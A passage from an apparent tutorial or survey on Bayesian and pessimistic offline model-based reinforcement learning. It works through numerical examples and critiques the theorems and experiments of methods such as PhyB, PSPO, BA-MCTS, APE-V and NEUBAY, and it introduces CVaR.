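In the running example, let k = 2 and λ = 2. PhyB drops the two models with next-state values of 6 and 8. The other two get weights proportional to e^(−1) and e^(−2), which normalize to 0.73 and 0.27, so the next-state value is 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 4 = 2.54. The plain mean of all four values is 5 and the minimum is 2. A very large λ would give 3, the unweighted mean of the two lowest values. The experiments use λ = 0.33, which gives 2.005 here.

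λ has the same units as the return. If a designer multiplies all the rewards by ten and leaves λ alone, PhyB moves closer to the worst case, although the decision problem hasn't changed. PMDB doesn't have this difficulty, because ranking the models ignores the size of the differences between them.

In practice, PhyB starts from a pool of 100 networks trained separately on D. At every training step it draws N = 10 of them, evaluates q for each and keeps the five with the lowest values. Each update needs predictions from all ten networks, and doubling N to 20 nearly doubles the training time, but the finished policy runs without these networks.

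Lin, Wang and Zheng also derive a likelihood ratio for PhyB, which is a weighted sum of PMDB's curves, one for each of the k lowest ranks. Since the weights fall as q rises, the peaks merge into a curve that only decreases, although they call the resulting belief multimodal. With equal weights, N = 10 and k = 5, the curve falls from 2 for the worst models to 1 at the median and 0 for the best. So PhyB, unlike PMDB with k = 2, favours the very worst models most. The derivation also treats the weights as fixed, although they depend on the values of the models drawn.

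The quality of the pool seems to matter more than the exact weights. Setting λ to 0.2 or 1 instead of 0.33 changed the scores by at most 5.4 per cent on the 12 datasets tested. Shrinking the pool from 100 networks to 20 lowered the scores on all 18 datasets, by up to 67 per cent.

### What PhyB's theorems establish

The first theorem in the PhyB paper states that repeated use of its Bellman equation converges, with no condition on λ, but the proof needs one. Raising q_i increases the term w_i q_i in the weighted average but also lowers the weight w_i, and the second effect can be stronger. With λ = 0.33 and two models with values 2 and 2.3, the average is 2.086. If the second model's value rises from 2.3 to 4, the average falls to 2.005 because that model loses nearly all its weight.

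To rule out trouble from this effect, the proof requires

λ > γΔ / (2(1 − γ)),

where Δ is the largest difference between the models' values q at any state–action pair. With γ = 0.99, λ must be at least 49.5 times Δ. The experiments use λ = 0.33, so the models may disagree by at most 0.0067. An expert half-cheetah earns about 12 per step, which adds up to a discounted return of roughly 1,200. Unless the rewards are rescaled, the proof therefore covers only models that agree to within about one part in 180,000. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the algorithm may well converge without meeting it, as the smooth training curves suggest. But the theorem doesn't explain why.

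Replacing the weighted average in the Bellman equation with the minimum of the objective that defines the weights would remove the condition. That minimum is −λ log Σ_i exp(−q_i/λ), which includes the entropy term. Raising every q_i by some amount would raise it by the same amount, and raising any single q_i would not lower it, so the equation would converge for every positive λ.

The same theorem bounds the difference between PhyB's finite-ensemble Q-values and the objective they approximate. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no error can exceed 200. But with k = 5 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is above 12,000 even for a problem with a single state and action.

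A further theorem concerns pessimism. Let δ be the probability that the ensemble doesn't contain the true model, and let d be the largest total variation distance, in that case, between the true model and the nearest mixture of the retained models. With r_max as the largest absolute reward, the theorem states that

average of (predicted return − true return) ≤ 2δγ² r_max d / (1 − γ)³ + λγ log k / (1 − γ).

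The theorem limits how far PhyB can overestimate the return, but doesn't rule out overestimation, even if the ensemble is certain to contain the true model. In that case δ = 0, but the second term remains, and is about 53 with λ = 0.33, k = 5 and γ = 0.99. The theorem therefore doesn't support Lin, Wang and Zheng's conclusion that the predicted return is then a strict lower bound on the true return. In the running example, PhyB's value of 2.54 is too high if the model at 2 is the true one.

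The proof of a real lower bound needs the stronger assumption that the true model is in the ensemble but never among the k lowest-valued models. If the true model were another draw from the pool, it would be among the lowest five of ten about half the time.

The first term is also hard to keep small. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, it is about two million times δd, so it exceeds the largest possible error of 200 unless δd is below about 0.0001. Lin, Wang and Zheng argue that good data coverage and a large pool make it easy to include the true model. But even a network that predicts well differs from the true dynamics, so the theorem depends on d being tiny.

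The experiments support PhyB's pessimism better than the theorem does. On half-cheetah and hopper, the predicted return followed the true return closely and stayed at or below it throughout training.

### Weighting models by agreement with the critic

PMDB and PhyB favour models with low values. Lin and colleagues propose a belief that favours models which agree with the critic, whether the value is low or high. Their method, Posterior Sampling-based Policy Optimization (PSPO), takes a batch of m state–action pairs from D or from simulated trajectories. For each model it computes the average squared Bellman residual, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

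F_i = (1/m) Σ_j [Q(s_j,a_j) − r(s_j,a_j) − γ E_{s'~T_i} V(s')]².

The weights are then

w_i ∝ b₀(T_i) exp(−βF_i).

This is the formula of the generalised posterior from the last section, with F_i as the loss. PMDB and PhyB compute separate weights for every state–action pair, but PSPO gives each model one weight for all pairs and keeps it fixed until the next update, when it computes new weights from the same prior b₀.

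In the running example, suppose the critic's value for the action is 6 and β = 1. The squared residuals of the models at 2, 4, 6 and 8 are 16, 4, 0 and 4. The model at 6 gets a weight of about 0.96, the models at 4 and 8 get about 0.02 each, and the model at 2 gets almost nothing. The weighted average is 6.00, so the critic's new target equals its old value.

### Can a wrong critic confirm itself?

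The score F_i uses the states and actions in D but not the next states, so it measures how well the learned critic and the learned model agree. For any given policy, every model, however wrong, has a Q-function that satisfies that model's Bellman equation exactly. If the critic equals this Q-function, a wrong model gets a perfect score.

In the running example, suppose the learner repeatedly replaces the critic's value with the weighted average of the four targets and then recomputes the weights. The critic settles at 7.96 if it starts at 8, at 6.00 if it starts at 5.5, at 4.00 if it starts at 4.5, and at 2.04 if it starts at 2. The same four models thus support four different answers, depending on the critic's starting value. If the model at 4 is the true one, a critic that starts at 8 settles on an overestimate of almost 4. With fixed equal weights, the critic would go to 5 from any start.

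| Method | Weight at 2 | at 4 | at 6 | at 8 | Next-state value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the belief | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| Robust MDP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| PMDB, N = 10, k = 2 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.51 |
| PhyB, k = 2, λ = 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.54 |
| PSPO, β = 1, critic at 6 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 6.00 |
| PSPO, β = 1, critic at 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 7.96 |

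Initial value estimates that are too low can be self-confirming just as easily, but the consequences differ because the policy favors actions with high Q-values. An untried action that the critic undervalues stays unused, while the policy shifts toward one that the critic overvalues, as in the model exploitation example at the start.

Lin and colleagues construct a similar example. From a starting state, one model leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth −1, and both models have the same prior weight. If q is the critic's value for the starting state, the first model gets weight 1/(1 + exp(−4βγq)), and the critic's next value is γ tanh(2βγq). With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, a value that starts at 0.01 rises to 0.02, then 0.04, and passes 0.9 after nine updates. It converges to about 0.94, with 98 per cent of the weight on the first model. A value that starts at −0.01 converges to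 about −0.94. Under Bayes' rule, a single real transition from the starting state would show which model is right, but the score doesn't use it.

They use the example to show that convergence to a unique answer needs a further condition. Let M be the largest possible Bellman residual, Δ the largest difference between two models' targets, Q_max the largest absolute value the critic may take, and η the strength of the policy regularisation. Their theorem guarantees a unique critic, belief and policy from any starting policy if

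βMΔ/(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γQ_max/η) < 1.

This condition is very demanding. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and Q_max = 100, M is about 200, because it must cover every critic within the limits, including one that values an action at −100 and everything after it at 100. With β = 1, the models' targets may then differ by no more than about 0.000025 even if the policy never changes, and by far less if it does. There is little need for a belief to choose between models that agree so closely. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that the condition holds in their neural-network experiments. They also point out that failing it doesn't imply divergence. In their two-model example, the critic always converges, though not always to the same value.

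The same paper measures how concentrated the weights were during training, using the effective number of models, which is the exponential of the entropy −Σ_i w_i log w_i. This number is 10 if all ten models have equal weight and 1 if one model has all the weight.

| Dataset, with β = 1 | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 5.2 | 3.7 |
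| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 1.4 | 3.4 |

On half-cheetah and walker2d, PSPO relied on only one or two of its ten models early in training, when the critic had learned least. It later spread the weight somewhat more widely, whereas a posterior usually concentrates as evidence accumulates. Part of the difference between robots may come from the scale of their rewards. An expert half-cheetah receives almost four times as much reward as an expert hopper, so errors of the same relative size give squared residuals about 14 times as large. With β = 5, the effective number of models on half-cheetah stayed between 1.1 and 1.2 throughout training.

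Low entropy alone doesn't show that the critic picked the wrong models, because entropy would also be low if one network were better and the critic had identified it. Testing whether the favoured models also predict held-out transitions best could distinguish the two cases, but the entropy figures don't include that comparison.

Other results are mixed. PSPO's predicted returns were consistently higher than the true returns, which fits a self-confirming critic, though model exploitation alone could cause the same gap. Lin and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that their method avoids pessimism, and note that the true return still rose almost steadily. They also found that the critic's targets tended to be lower where the models disagreed more, but the correlation was modest (−0.30).

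The best evidence for the score is that replacing its weights with equal ones lowered the average result on all 18 datasets, by 2 to 68 per cent. The critic must therefore carry some useful information about the models. This information probably comes from the recorded transitions, which PSPO mixes with simulated ones during training. These should keep the critic roughly right on familiar actions, and a model inconsistent with the critic there loses weight everywhere. This protects the learner as long as the models that do well on familiar actions are also better elsewhere, which we can't establish from D.

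### Posteriors or risk preferences?

A posterior over dynamics should depend on the prior and the data, not on what the learner wants. One way to test this is to change the rewards. Suppose two learners have the same dataset and the same four models, evaluate the same policy, and know their own reward functions. The second learner's rewards are the first's with the sign reversed, so the models' values q are 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first learner and −2, −4, −6 and −8 for the second. Under Bayes' rule, both learners have the same belief. Under PhyB with k = 2 and λ = 2, the first learner gives the model it values at 8 no weight, while the second gives it 0.73. PMDB's weights reverse in the same way.

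PMDB and PhyB therefore express risk preferences as beliefs. This is mathematically valid because a pessimistic average over one belief often equals a plain average over another, and writing it as a plain average lets the learner use standard algorithms. Lin, Wang and Zheng compare PhyB's selection of low values to CVaR, the mean of the worst outcomes, which supports this reading. If λ is very large, PhyB gives equal weight to the lowest k of N values, and the result is the CVaR of all N values at level k/N.

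They nevertheless argue that PhyB is Bayesian because the values q_i depend on the dataset, so the data drive the change from prior to posterior. But dependence on data isn't enough. A farmer who always plans for the driest of ten forecasts also relies on data, but hasn't learned that the driest forecast is the most probable. A likelihood has to measure how well a model accounts for the observations, and PhyB does this only earlier, when the networks learn from D.

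Guo and colleagues claim more cautiously that PMDB is probably doing some form of posterior inference in which the evidence comes from the reward function. They build on a known formulation of control as inference, in which the learner conditions on having acted optimally and treats high rewards as evidence of optimal action. Exact inference of this kind would favour models with high returns, because success is more probable in them. PMDB's belief instead favours models with low returns because its designers chose a pessimistic form for the approximate posterior, so the pessimism is assumed rather than inferred from the evidence. The initial belief b, by contrast, can be a genuine posterior, computed from D by Bayes' rule, to which the game then adds caution.

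PSPO passes the test with reversed rewards because the squared residuals, and therefore the weights, stay the same when the critic's values change sign along with the rewards. Its belief therefore doesn't favor good or bad outcomes. Other changes to the rewards do alter the belief. If all rewards are zero and the critic correctly predicts zero everywhere, every model gets the same weight, even if some fit the data much worse.

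Lin and colleagues state that PSPO's belief differs from a posterior based on observed transitions, and they defend it as a generalised posterior. The formula has that form, but Bissiri and colleagues justified that form for losses on data and required coherence, which PSPO lacks. PSPO averages the residuals over a batch instead of adding them up, so a thousand pairs count for no more than ten, and it starts each update from the original prior. Its weights are better understood as a rule for choosing training simulators that suit the current critic.

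PMDB and PhyB are designed to predict low returns, so a user shouldn't read their predictions as forecasts, unlike the median return that SOReL reports. None of the three methods updates its weights after deployment, but a Bayes-adaptive agent keeps updating its belief. If it started with PhyB's weights from the example and the model at 8 were true, it could never learn this, because that model's weight is zero and Bayes' rule can't raise it.

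## How is a policy trained to do well on average over the posterior?

PMDB, PhyB and PSPO adjust the models' weights based on the critic, whereas a risk-neutral learner takes the weights from the data and maximises the average return under those weights. The Bayes-optimal policy can be computed only for tiny problems, so practical methods search a tree of simulated futures, give the policy the current belief as an extra input, or give it a memory from which it can infer the relevant information.

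### Tree search with root sampling

Monte Carlo tree search chooses an action by simulating many episodes from the current state. For every history h that it has simulated, it stores the number of visits N(h), the number of times N(h,a) it then took action a, and the average return Q(h,a) that followed. In each new simulation it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(h,a) + c √(log N(h) / N(h,a)).

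The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. Over time, most simulations follow the promising actions.

In 2012, Guez, Silver and Dayan applied Monte Carlo tree search to the Bayes-adaptive MDP with an algorithm called BAMCP. At the start of each simulation, BAMCP draws one model from the current belief and uses it for the whole simulation, a technique called root sampling. This avoids updating the belief after every simulated step, which is slow when the posterior is complicated.

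Among the simulations that reach a given history, each model nevertheless appears in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose 1,000 simulations take an action that leads to state A with probability 0.8 under model 1 and 0.5 under model 2, the two models from the first section, and that 500 simulations use each model. About 400 simulations with model 1 and 250 with model 2 reach A. Of the 650 that continue from A, 62 per cent use model 1, which is also its posterior probability after one observation of A. The same holds for longer histories, because the search picks its actions from the history alone and the action probabilities therefore cancel, as the behaviour policy's probabilities do in Bayes' rule.

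With enough simulations, BAMCP chooses a nearly Bayes-optimal action. But it requires finite sets of states and actions, and it finds an action only for the agent's current situation, so the agent has to search again at every step.

### Continuous states and actions

In a continuous space, two simulations almost never reach the same next state, so every simulation would start a new branch and the tree would never accumulate statistics below its first level. Chen and colleagues solve this with double progressive widening, which limits the number of branches. A history visited N times may have about N^α actions, with α between 0 and 1, so for α = 0.5 a hundred visits allow about ten actions. The search draws new actions from the current policy. A similar limit applies to the next states that follow an action. When that limit is reached, the search returns to the stored next state with the fewest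 visits.

Reusing stored states breaks root sampling. Suppose model 1 predicts that a robot will land 1 metre away, and model 2 predicts 2 metres. A simulation with model 1 stores a landing at 1 metre. A later simulation may draw model 2 but reuse this landing, which is very unlikely under model 2. Simulations that continue from there give model 2 too much weight.

Chen and colleagues therefore redraw a model from the weighted ensemble at every new step, update the weights as in the second section, and store them with the new state. This takes little compute or memory with an ensemble, because the belief is only a list of K numbers.

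The search stops at a depth d and uses the critic's value for everything beyond it. Let E be the number of simulations and ε the largest error of the critic at that depth. Chen and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the error in the estimated value of the starting point is at most

C E^(−c) + γ^d ε,

where C and c are positive constants. More simulations shrink only the first term. With γ = 0.99 and a depth of 10, 90 per cent of the critic's error remains however long the search runs.

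### Turning search results into a policy

Searching at every step would be too slow for a robot, so Chen and colleagues search only during training. Their algorithm, BA-MCTS, produces training data as follows:

1. Draw a state from D. Starting from equal weights, apply Bayes' rule to the recorded transitions that led to it.
2. Run the search, and draw an action with probability proportional to the number of times the search tried it.
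3. Draw the reward and next state from the weighted ensemble, and update the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a short segment, and store the transitions.

Meanwhile, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, trains the policy and the critic on the stored transitions. The search affects the policy only by determining which actions appear in this data. A variant, BA-MCTS-SL, instead trains the policy to imitate the search's action choices. It scored about as well overall but performed poorly on the walker2d robot, where it needed a reasonable starting policy.

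Step 1 uses the data twice, because the networks were already trained on the same recorded transitions. It will therefore give too much weight to a network that has memorised an episode.

BA-MCTS is pessimistic because it subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward. The penalty is λ times the standard deviation of r_i + γq_i across the ensemble, where r_i is the reward that model i predicts and q_i is the critic's value for the next state it predicts. In the last section's example, the next-state values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a standard deviation of 2.24, so with λ = 1 the average of 5 falls to 2.76. The theorem about the search concerns the value in this penalised problem. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the average score dropped.

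### How well the search works

To test whether updated weights predict better than equal ones, Chen and colleagues replayed the actions of simulated rollouts in the true environment. Updating the weights lowered the combined error for states and rewards on 10 of 12 D4RL datasets, but it lowered the error for states alone on only 8. The combined error fell from 201.5 to 37.6 on hopper's medium-expert dataset, but never changed by more than 4 per cent on half-cheetah. Since simulated steps contain no new evidence, the improvement must come from the recorded steps that set the starting weights, or from staying with one network instead of switching between networks.

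On the same 12 datasets, BA-MCTS averages 80.3. MOBILE, a pessimistic method with the same kind of penalty but no belief updates or search, averages 76.5, and CBOP, which combines a posterior with pessimism in another way, averages 73.9. Chen and colleagues obtained the MOBILE and CBOP scores by running the public code. The published scores, as listed by Ni and colleagues, average 80.0 for MOBILE and 79.3 for CBOP, which would reduce BA-MCTS's lead over MOBILE to 0.3 points. More than half of the discrepancy for MOBILE comes from one hopper dataset, on which it scored 8.0 in the new runs and 31.9 in the published ones.

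A test on nuclear fusion better separates the contributions of belief updates and search. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and the agent had to make the plasma's temperature, its rotation or a measure of its pressure follow a target. Chen and colleagues started from an existing offline method, added belief updates and then the search.

| Method | Average return over three tasks |
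|---|---|
| Existing method, equal weights | −71.0 |
| With belief updates | −28.0 |
| With belief updates and search | −20.6 |

Belief updates account for about 85 per cent of the improvement. The search helped on all three tasks, but the gains were about as large as the variation between the three runs of each method. A neural network trained on data from a real tokamak served as the true environment and generated the dataset, so an ensemble of similar networks may fit that network better than it would fit a real plasma.

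### Giving the policy the belief

APE-V (Ghosh et al., 2022) keeps an ensemble of n Q-functions instead of dynamics models. Each Q-function represents the values that would be correct in one possible environment. The policy π(a|s,w) and the Q-functions Q_i(s,w,a) both take the list of weights w as an input.

During training, the learner draws a transition from the dataset D and random weights w, which represent a belief over the models. It trains the policy to choose actions with a high weighted average Q-value, Σ_i w_i Q_i(s,w,a). Because the weights vary, the policy learns how to act under any belief it may later hold. The learner trains each Q-function with the ordinary Bellman equation, except that it uses updated weights at the next state, so the Q-values reflect how the policy will adapt.

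Bayes' rule would need the probability of the transition in each environment, which a Q-function doesn't provide. APE-V uses the squared Bellman error in its place:

w'_i ∝ w_i exp(−[Q_i(s,w,a) − r − γ E_{a'~π} Q_i(s',w,a')]²).

PSPO scores its models by a similar error, but with a next state that the model predicts. After deployment, APE-V's update uses the reward and next state that the agent observed.

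This evidence concerns only values, so the update depends on how the designer sets the rewards. Suppose leaving a room earns a reward of 1, and one Q-function gives pushing a locked door a value of 1, as if the door were open. The push fails, so the reward is 0 and the agent stays in a state whose value under this Q-function is still 1. With γ = 0.99 the error is only 0.01, and the weight hardly changes. If each step instead gives a reward of −1 until the agent leaves, the error is 0.99, and the weight falls by more than 60 per cent before rescaling. Multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply the exponent by 100.

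Ghosh and colleagues found that APE-V had the highest success rate in the four-door room from the second section. It often succeeded even when only one of its Q-functions was right about the image. A pessimistic policy did badly in such cases because a single wrong Q-function was enough to steer it away from the right door. The trained agent also shortened its path by trying nearby doors before distant ones, instead of simply starting with the most likely. Applying the weight updates to Q-functions trained without them helped too, but less.

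In a maze game, the dataset covered every location in the training mazes, so the agent was uncertain only about new mazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79 per cent of the new ones, while a pessimistic agent with the same kind of ensemble solved 75 per cent. After training on 200 mazes, they solved 31 and 23 per cent.

The gains on D4RL are smaller. On five medium-quality datasets, APE-V averages 81.1, while SAC-N, a pessimistic method that uses the lowest of several value estimates, averages 80.0. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these datasets seldom leave several clearly different possibilities open. APE-V is also partly pessimistic here, since it trains each of its Q-functions with SAC-N. The comparison therefore measures what adaptation adds to a pessimistic method, and doesn't show how well averaging would do without pessimism.

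### NEUBAY: a policy with a memory

Ni and colleagues stay closer to the plain average. Their algorithm, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), subtracts no penalty and never computes a belief during an episode. It first trains 128 networks on D, keeps the 100 with the lowest error on held-out data and gives them equal weight. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw one network and keep it for the whole rollout.
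2. Draw a random point in a recorded episode, and feed the episode up to that point to the policy's memory.
3. Let the policy act in the drawn network.
4. Stop if the episode ends, or if the ensemble's disagreement U(s,a) exceeds its largest value on the dataset.
5. Train the policy and the critic on the recorded and the simulated steps.

The policy's memory is a recurrent network that must span up to 1,000 steps. The effects of small changes in its parameters add up over that many steps, so Ni and colleagues train the network with a learning rate up to 300 times lower than the one they use for the rest of the policy.

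In step 2, NEUBAY draws the network without regard to the recorded steps, so they carry no information about which network will generate the remaining steps. In training, the policy can identify the network only from the simulated steps, whereas after deployment all the evidence comes from the real environment. BA-MCTS instead uses the recorded steps to set its weights.

The training loss in step 5 is

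κ × (average loss on recorded steps) + (1 − κ) × (average loss on simulated steps).

Earlier model-based methods often set κ to 0.05, but NEUBAY usually needs 0.5 or 0.8. Ni and colleagues describe a large κ as mild regularisation, since it limits how much the policy relies on the networks. So although the algorithm's objective is neutral, its training still relies on the dataset.

### Why long rollouts reduce overestimation

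Most model-based methods for offline learning stop their rollouts after 1 to 20 steps, before prediction errors can build up. When a rollout stops in the middle of an episode, the critic's own estimate has to stand in for everything that would have followed. After H simulated steps, the target for the first action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q(h_H,a_H),

where h_H is the history at the cut-off and a_H the action that the policy chooses there. The last term, the bootstrap value, is often too high because the policy favours actions that the critic overvalues. If no rollout continues past the cut-off, no simulated reward ever corrects the critic there. An uncertainty penalty would hold these values down, but NEUBAY has none.

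To see how the error spreads, let ε be the critic's error at the cut-off, measured against the policy's value in the drawn network. Let e_j be the error j steps earlier, and δ_j the part of it that training fails to remove. The target at each step contains the next value multiplied by γ, so

e_j ≤ δ_j + γe_{j−1}, with e_0 = ε.

Substituting each inequality into the next gives

e_H ≤ δ_H + γδ_{H−1} + … + γ^(H−1) δ_1 + γ^H ε.

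The error at the cut-off is thus multiplied by γ^H at the start of the rollout. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.90 for 10 steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.08 for 256.

Repeated training makes the difference much larger, because the critic is trained on targets that include its own bootstrap value. Suppose the simulated rewards are exact, and the critic always overestimates states at the cut-off by 1 unit more than states at the start. The overestimate e at the start then settles where e = γ^H (e + 1), which is 9.5 units for rollouts of 10 steps, 1.1 for 64 and 0.08 for 256.

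The bound measures errors against the policy's value in the learned network, not in the true environment. A longer rollout relies less on the critic and more on the network's simulated rewards, so it helps only if those rewards stay accurate.

### Keeping long rollouts realistic

A network's prediction is the input for its next prediction, so its errors can grow exponentially. An error that grew by 10 per cent at each step would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. NEUBAY limits this growth with layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed overall size for every input.

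Ni and colleagues explain the effect by a limit on how far the predicted state can move. The network predicts the change s' − s by multiplying a vector of k normalised features by a weight matrix W. The feature vector has length √k, so no predicted change can be larger than √k‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. After H steps, the predicted state can be at most H√k‖W‖ from where it started, and this limit grows in proportion to H rather than exponentially. It keeps the predictions from reaching absurd values, though they can still be wrong.

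They checked this by replaying recorded actions in networks trained on each of six datasets, using three sets of recordings per dataset. Without layer normalisation, the largest errors exploded in 16 of the 18 combinations and the median error exploded in 12. With layer normalisation, neither exploded in any combination.

The stopping rule in step 4 then ends rollouts that leave the region where the networks agree. The threshold matters a great deal because the networks disagree somewhat even on the dataset D. With a threshold at the 90th percentile of the disagreement on D, a rollout that resembled the data would stop with probability 0.1 at each step, or after about 10 steps on average. Ni and colleagues instead used the maximum, and in 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the dataset.

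### Which parts of NEUBAY matter

Ni and colleagues changed one part of the algorithm at a time. The table gives average scores from the 2026 conference version. Besides the D4RL and NeoRL locomotion datasets, the table covers Adroit, in which a robotic arm and hand manipulate objects, and AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal. The last two averages leave out five datasets on which NEUBAY scored close to zero.

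| Setting | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: 100 networks, threshold at the maximum, memory | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 20 networks | 71.6 | 60.3 | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| 5 networks | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| Threshold at the 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| Threshold at the 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| Threshold at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
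| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

Rollout length has by far the largest effect outside AntMaze. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, scores were 5 or less on 16 of the 28 datasets, and the critic's estimates rose far above the policy's actual returns, as the derivation predicts. With fixed-length rollouts, the average score on D4RL locomotion is 14.8 with 3 steps, 24.8 with 10 and 70.6 with 256. Most of the benefit therefore comes from length alone. Stopping where the networks disagree adds another 10 points on D4RL locomotion, but only about 2 on NeoRL.

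A larger ensemble also helps, though 20 networks are enough for most of the performance. Part of NEUBAY's stability comes from its critic, which bases each target on the lower of two estimates drawn from a set of ten, also a mild form of caution. Replacing this critic with ordinary SAC lowers the D4RL average to 70.3, about as much as cutting the ensemble from 100 networks to 20.

The result for memory is more surprising, since the argument for Bayes-adaptive policies is that they can use what they observe. Removing memory lowers the average D4RL score by 4.3 points, but this is entirely due to one hopper dataset, where the score falls from 110.6 to 47.2. On the other 11 datasets, the agent without memory does slightly better, averaging 78.4 against 77.4, and it also scores higher on NeoRL. Ni and colleagues suggest that the models differ little in these tasks, and that a single observation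 may often be enough to identify the model. So on most of the walking and running tasks, NEUBAY's scores come more from training on many models with long rollouts than from learning during the test episode.

Memory is essential in AntMaze. Ni and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about the maze's layout, which the agent can reduce only by moving through the maze. But the agent also can't see the goal's exact position, and memory would help it search for the goal even if it knew the dynamics perfectly. The memory ablation therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from identifying the dynamics.

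These comparisons somewhat favour the default settings. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues tried combinations of κ and the memory's learning rate, up to 15 on D4RL locomotion, and chose the one that scored best in the true environment. They reused these values for the other rows, retuning κ only for the agent without memory. An offline learner couldn't tune in the true environment, so they propose using the learned posterior instead, much as SOReL does. Retuning is unlikely to close a gap as wide as the one between 80.1 and 22.5, but it might narrow the smaller ones.

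### What the agent computes after deployment

| Method | Computation at each real step | Where the evidence is kept |
|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | A new tree search | The updated posterior |
| BA-MCTS | One pass through the policy network | The history given to the policy |
| APE-V | One pass through the policy network and a Bellman error for each Q-function | The list of weights |
| NEUBAY | One update of the memory and one pass through the policy network | The memory |

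BAMCP does most of its computation after deployment, so it can run more simulations for a difficult decision. The other methods do most of theirs in advance. On the half-cheetah medium-expert dataset, NEUBAY took about 6 hours to train its ensemble of networks and 4.4 hours to train the agent, but the trained agent runs without the ensemble.

The drawback is that a trained policy handles only the kinds of history it met in training. The real robot will match none of the 100 networks exactly, and NEUBAY's training does not determine how the memory should respond to a history that none of them could have produced. The disagreement U(s,a) could be used to detect unfamiliar states, but the agent no longer computes it. With APE-V, an operator can at least see from the weights which Q-function the agent currently relies on. But the rule rescales the weights to sum to one after every step, so a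 Q-function can gain weight while its own predictions are poor, as long as the others do worse. An operator who wanted a warning would have to monitor the Bellman errors directly.

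## How does CVaR make a policy pessimistic?

A policy with a high average return over the posterior can still do badly in some of the models. In the example with a safe and a risky action, the Bayes-optimal policy averages 7.7, but if model B is true it earns 5.4, less than the 6 from always taking the safe action. To protect against such cases, a learner can maximise the average of the worst outcomes instead of the average of all outcomes. The usual measure for this is the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

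### The mean of the worst outcomes

Let Z be a random return, and let VaR_u(Z), the value at risk, be its u-quantile: the lowest value z for which Z is at most z with probability u or more. CVaR at level α averages these quantiles over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du.

At α = 1, CVaR is the mean return, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst possible return. Some authors write 0.9 for the worst tenth, but here α is always the size of the tail, so the worst tenth is α = 0.1.

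In the example, the agent that tries the risky action once and then keeps the better action earns 10 or 5.4, each with probability 1/2. For α up to 0.5, the tail contains only returns of 5.4, so the CVaR is 5.4. For larger α, the tail also includes some returns of 10:

CVaR_α = [0.5 × 5.4 + (α − 0.5) × 10]/α = 10 − 2.3/α.

This equals 6 at α = 0.575, so the agent should take the safe action below that level and the risky action above it.

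CVaR also has a dual form, in which an adversary reweights the outcomes. If outcome j has probability p_j and return z_j, then

CVaR_α(Z) = min_ξ Σ_j p_j ξ_j z_j, with 0 ≤ ξ_j ≤ 1/α and Σ_j p_j ξ_j = 1.

The adversary may make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely. At α = 0.8, it can multiply the probability of earning 5.4 by 1.25, from 0.5 to 0.625, which leaves 0.375 for earning 10. The reweighted average is 7.125, the same as 10 − 2.3/0.8. This dual form explains why CVaR makes a policy pessimistic about untried actions. Reweighting the models doesn't change an action's average return if they agree on it, but can lower it a lot if they disagree, as they tend to for untried actions.

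### What counts as an outcome?

With a posterior over models, Z in the definition could stand for several random quantities. Suppose an agent always plays the risky action. With one model per episode, it earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, and its CVaR at 0.1 is 0. If a simulator redraws the model at every step, the agent's total reward is distributed like the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. The chance of earning 0 is only 1/1,024, and the CVaR at 0.1 is about 2.3. The independent draws average out, so most of the risk disappears from the simulation.

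Applying CVaR at every step, instead of once to the total, brings the value back to 0. Each step's reward is 0 with probability 1/2, so the worst tenth of outcomes at each step is all zeros, and the ten values add up to 0. Applying CVaR at every step is called nested or dynamic risk, and applying it once to the total is called static risk. For this policy, nested risk with a fresh model drawn at each step equals static risk with one model kept throughout, at every α. The two agree because adding up the tails of independent steps treats all the steps as going wrong together, which is correct when a single unknown model determines all ten rewards.

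Nested risk gives the wrong value when outcomes depend on genuine chance. Suppose the example had a third action, which tosses a coin that the agent knows to be fair and pays 1 for heads. This action is identical to the risky one in the mean transition model, so nested risk also values ten tosses at 0. The table compares three ways of choosing the worst tenth.

| Policy over 10 steps | Worst models, by expected return | Worst total returns | Worst outcomes at every step, frozen belief |
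|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Try the risky action once, keep the better action | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1 |
| Always risky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
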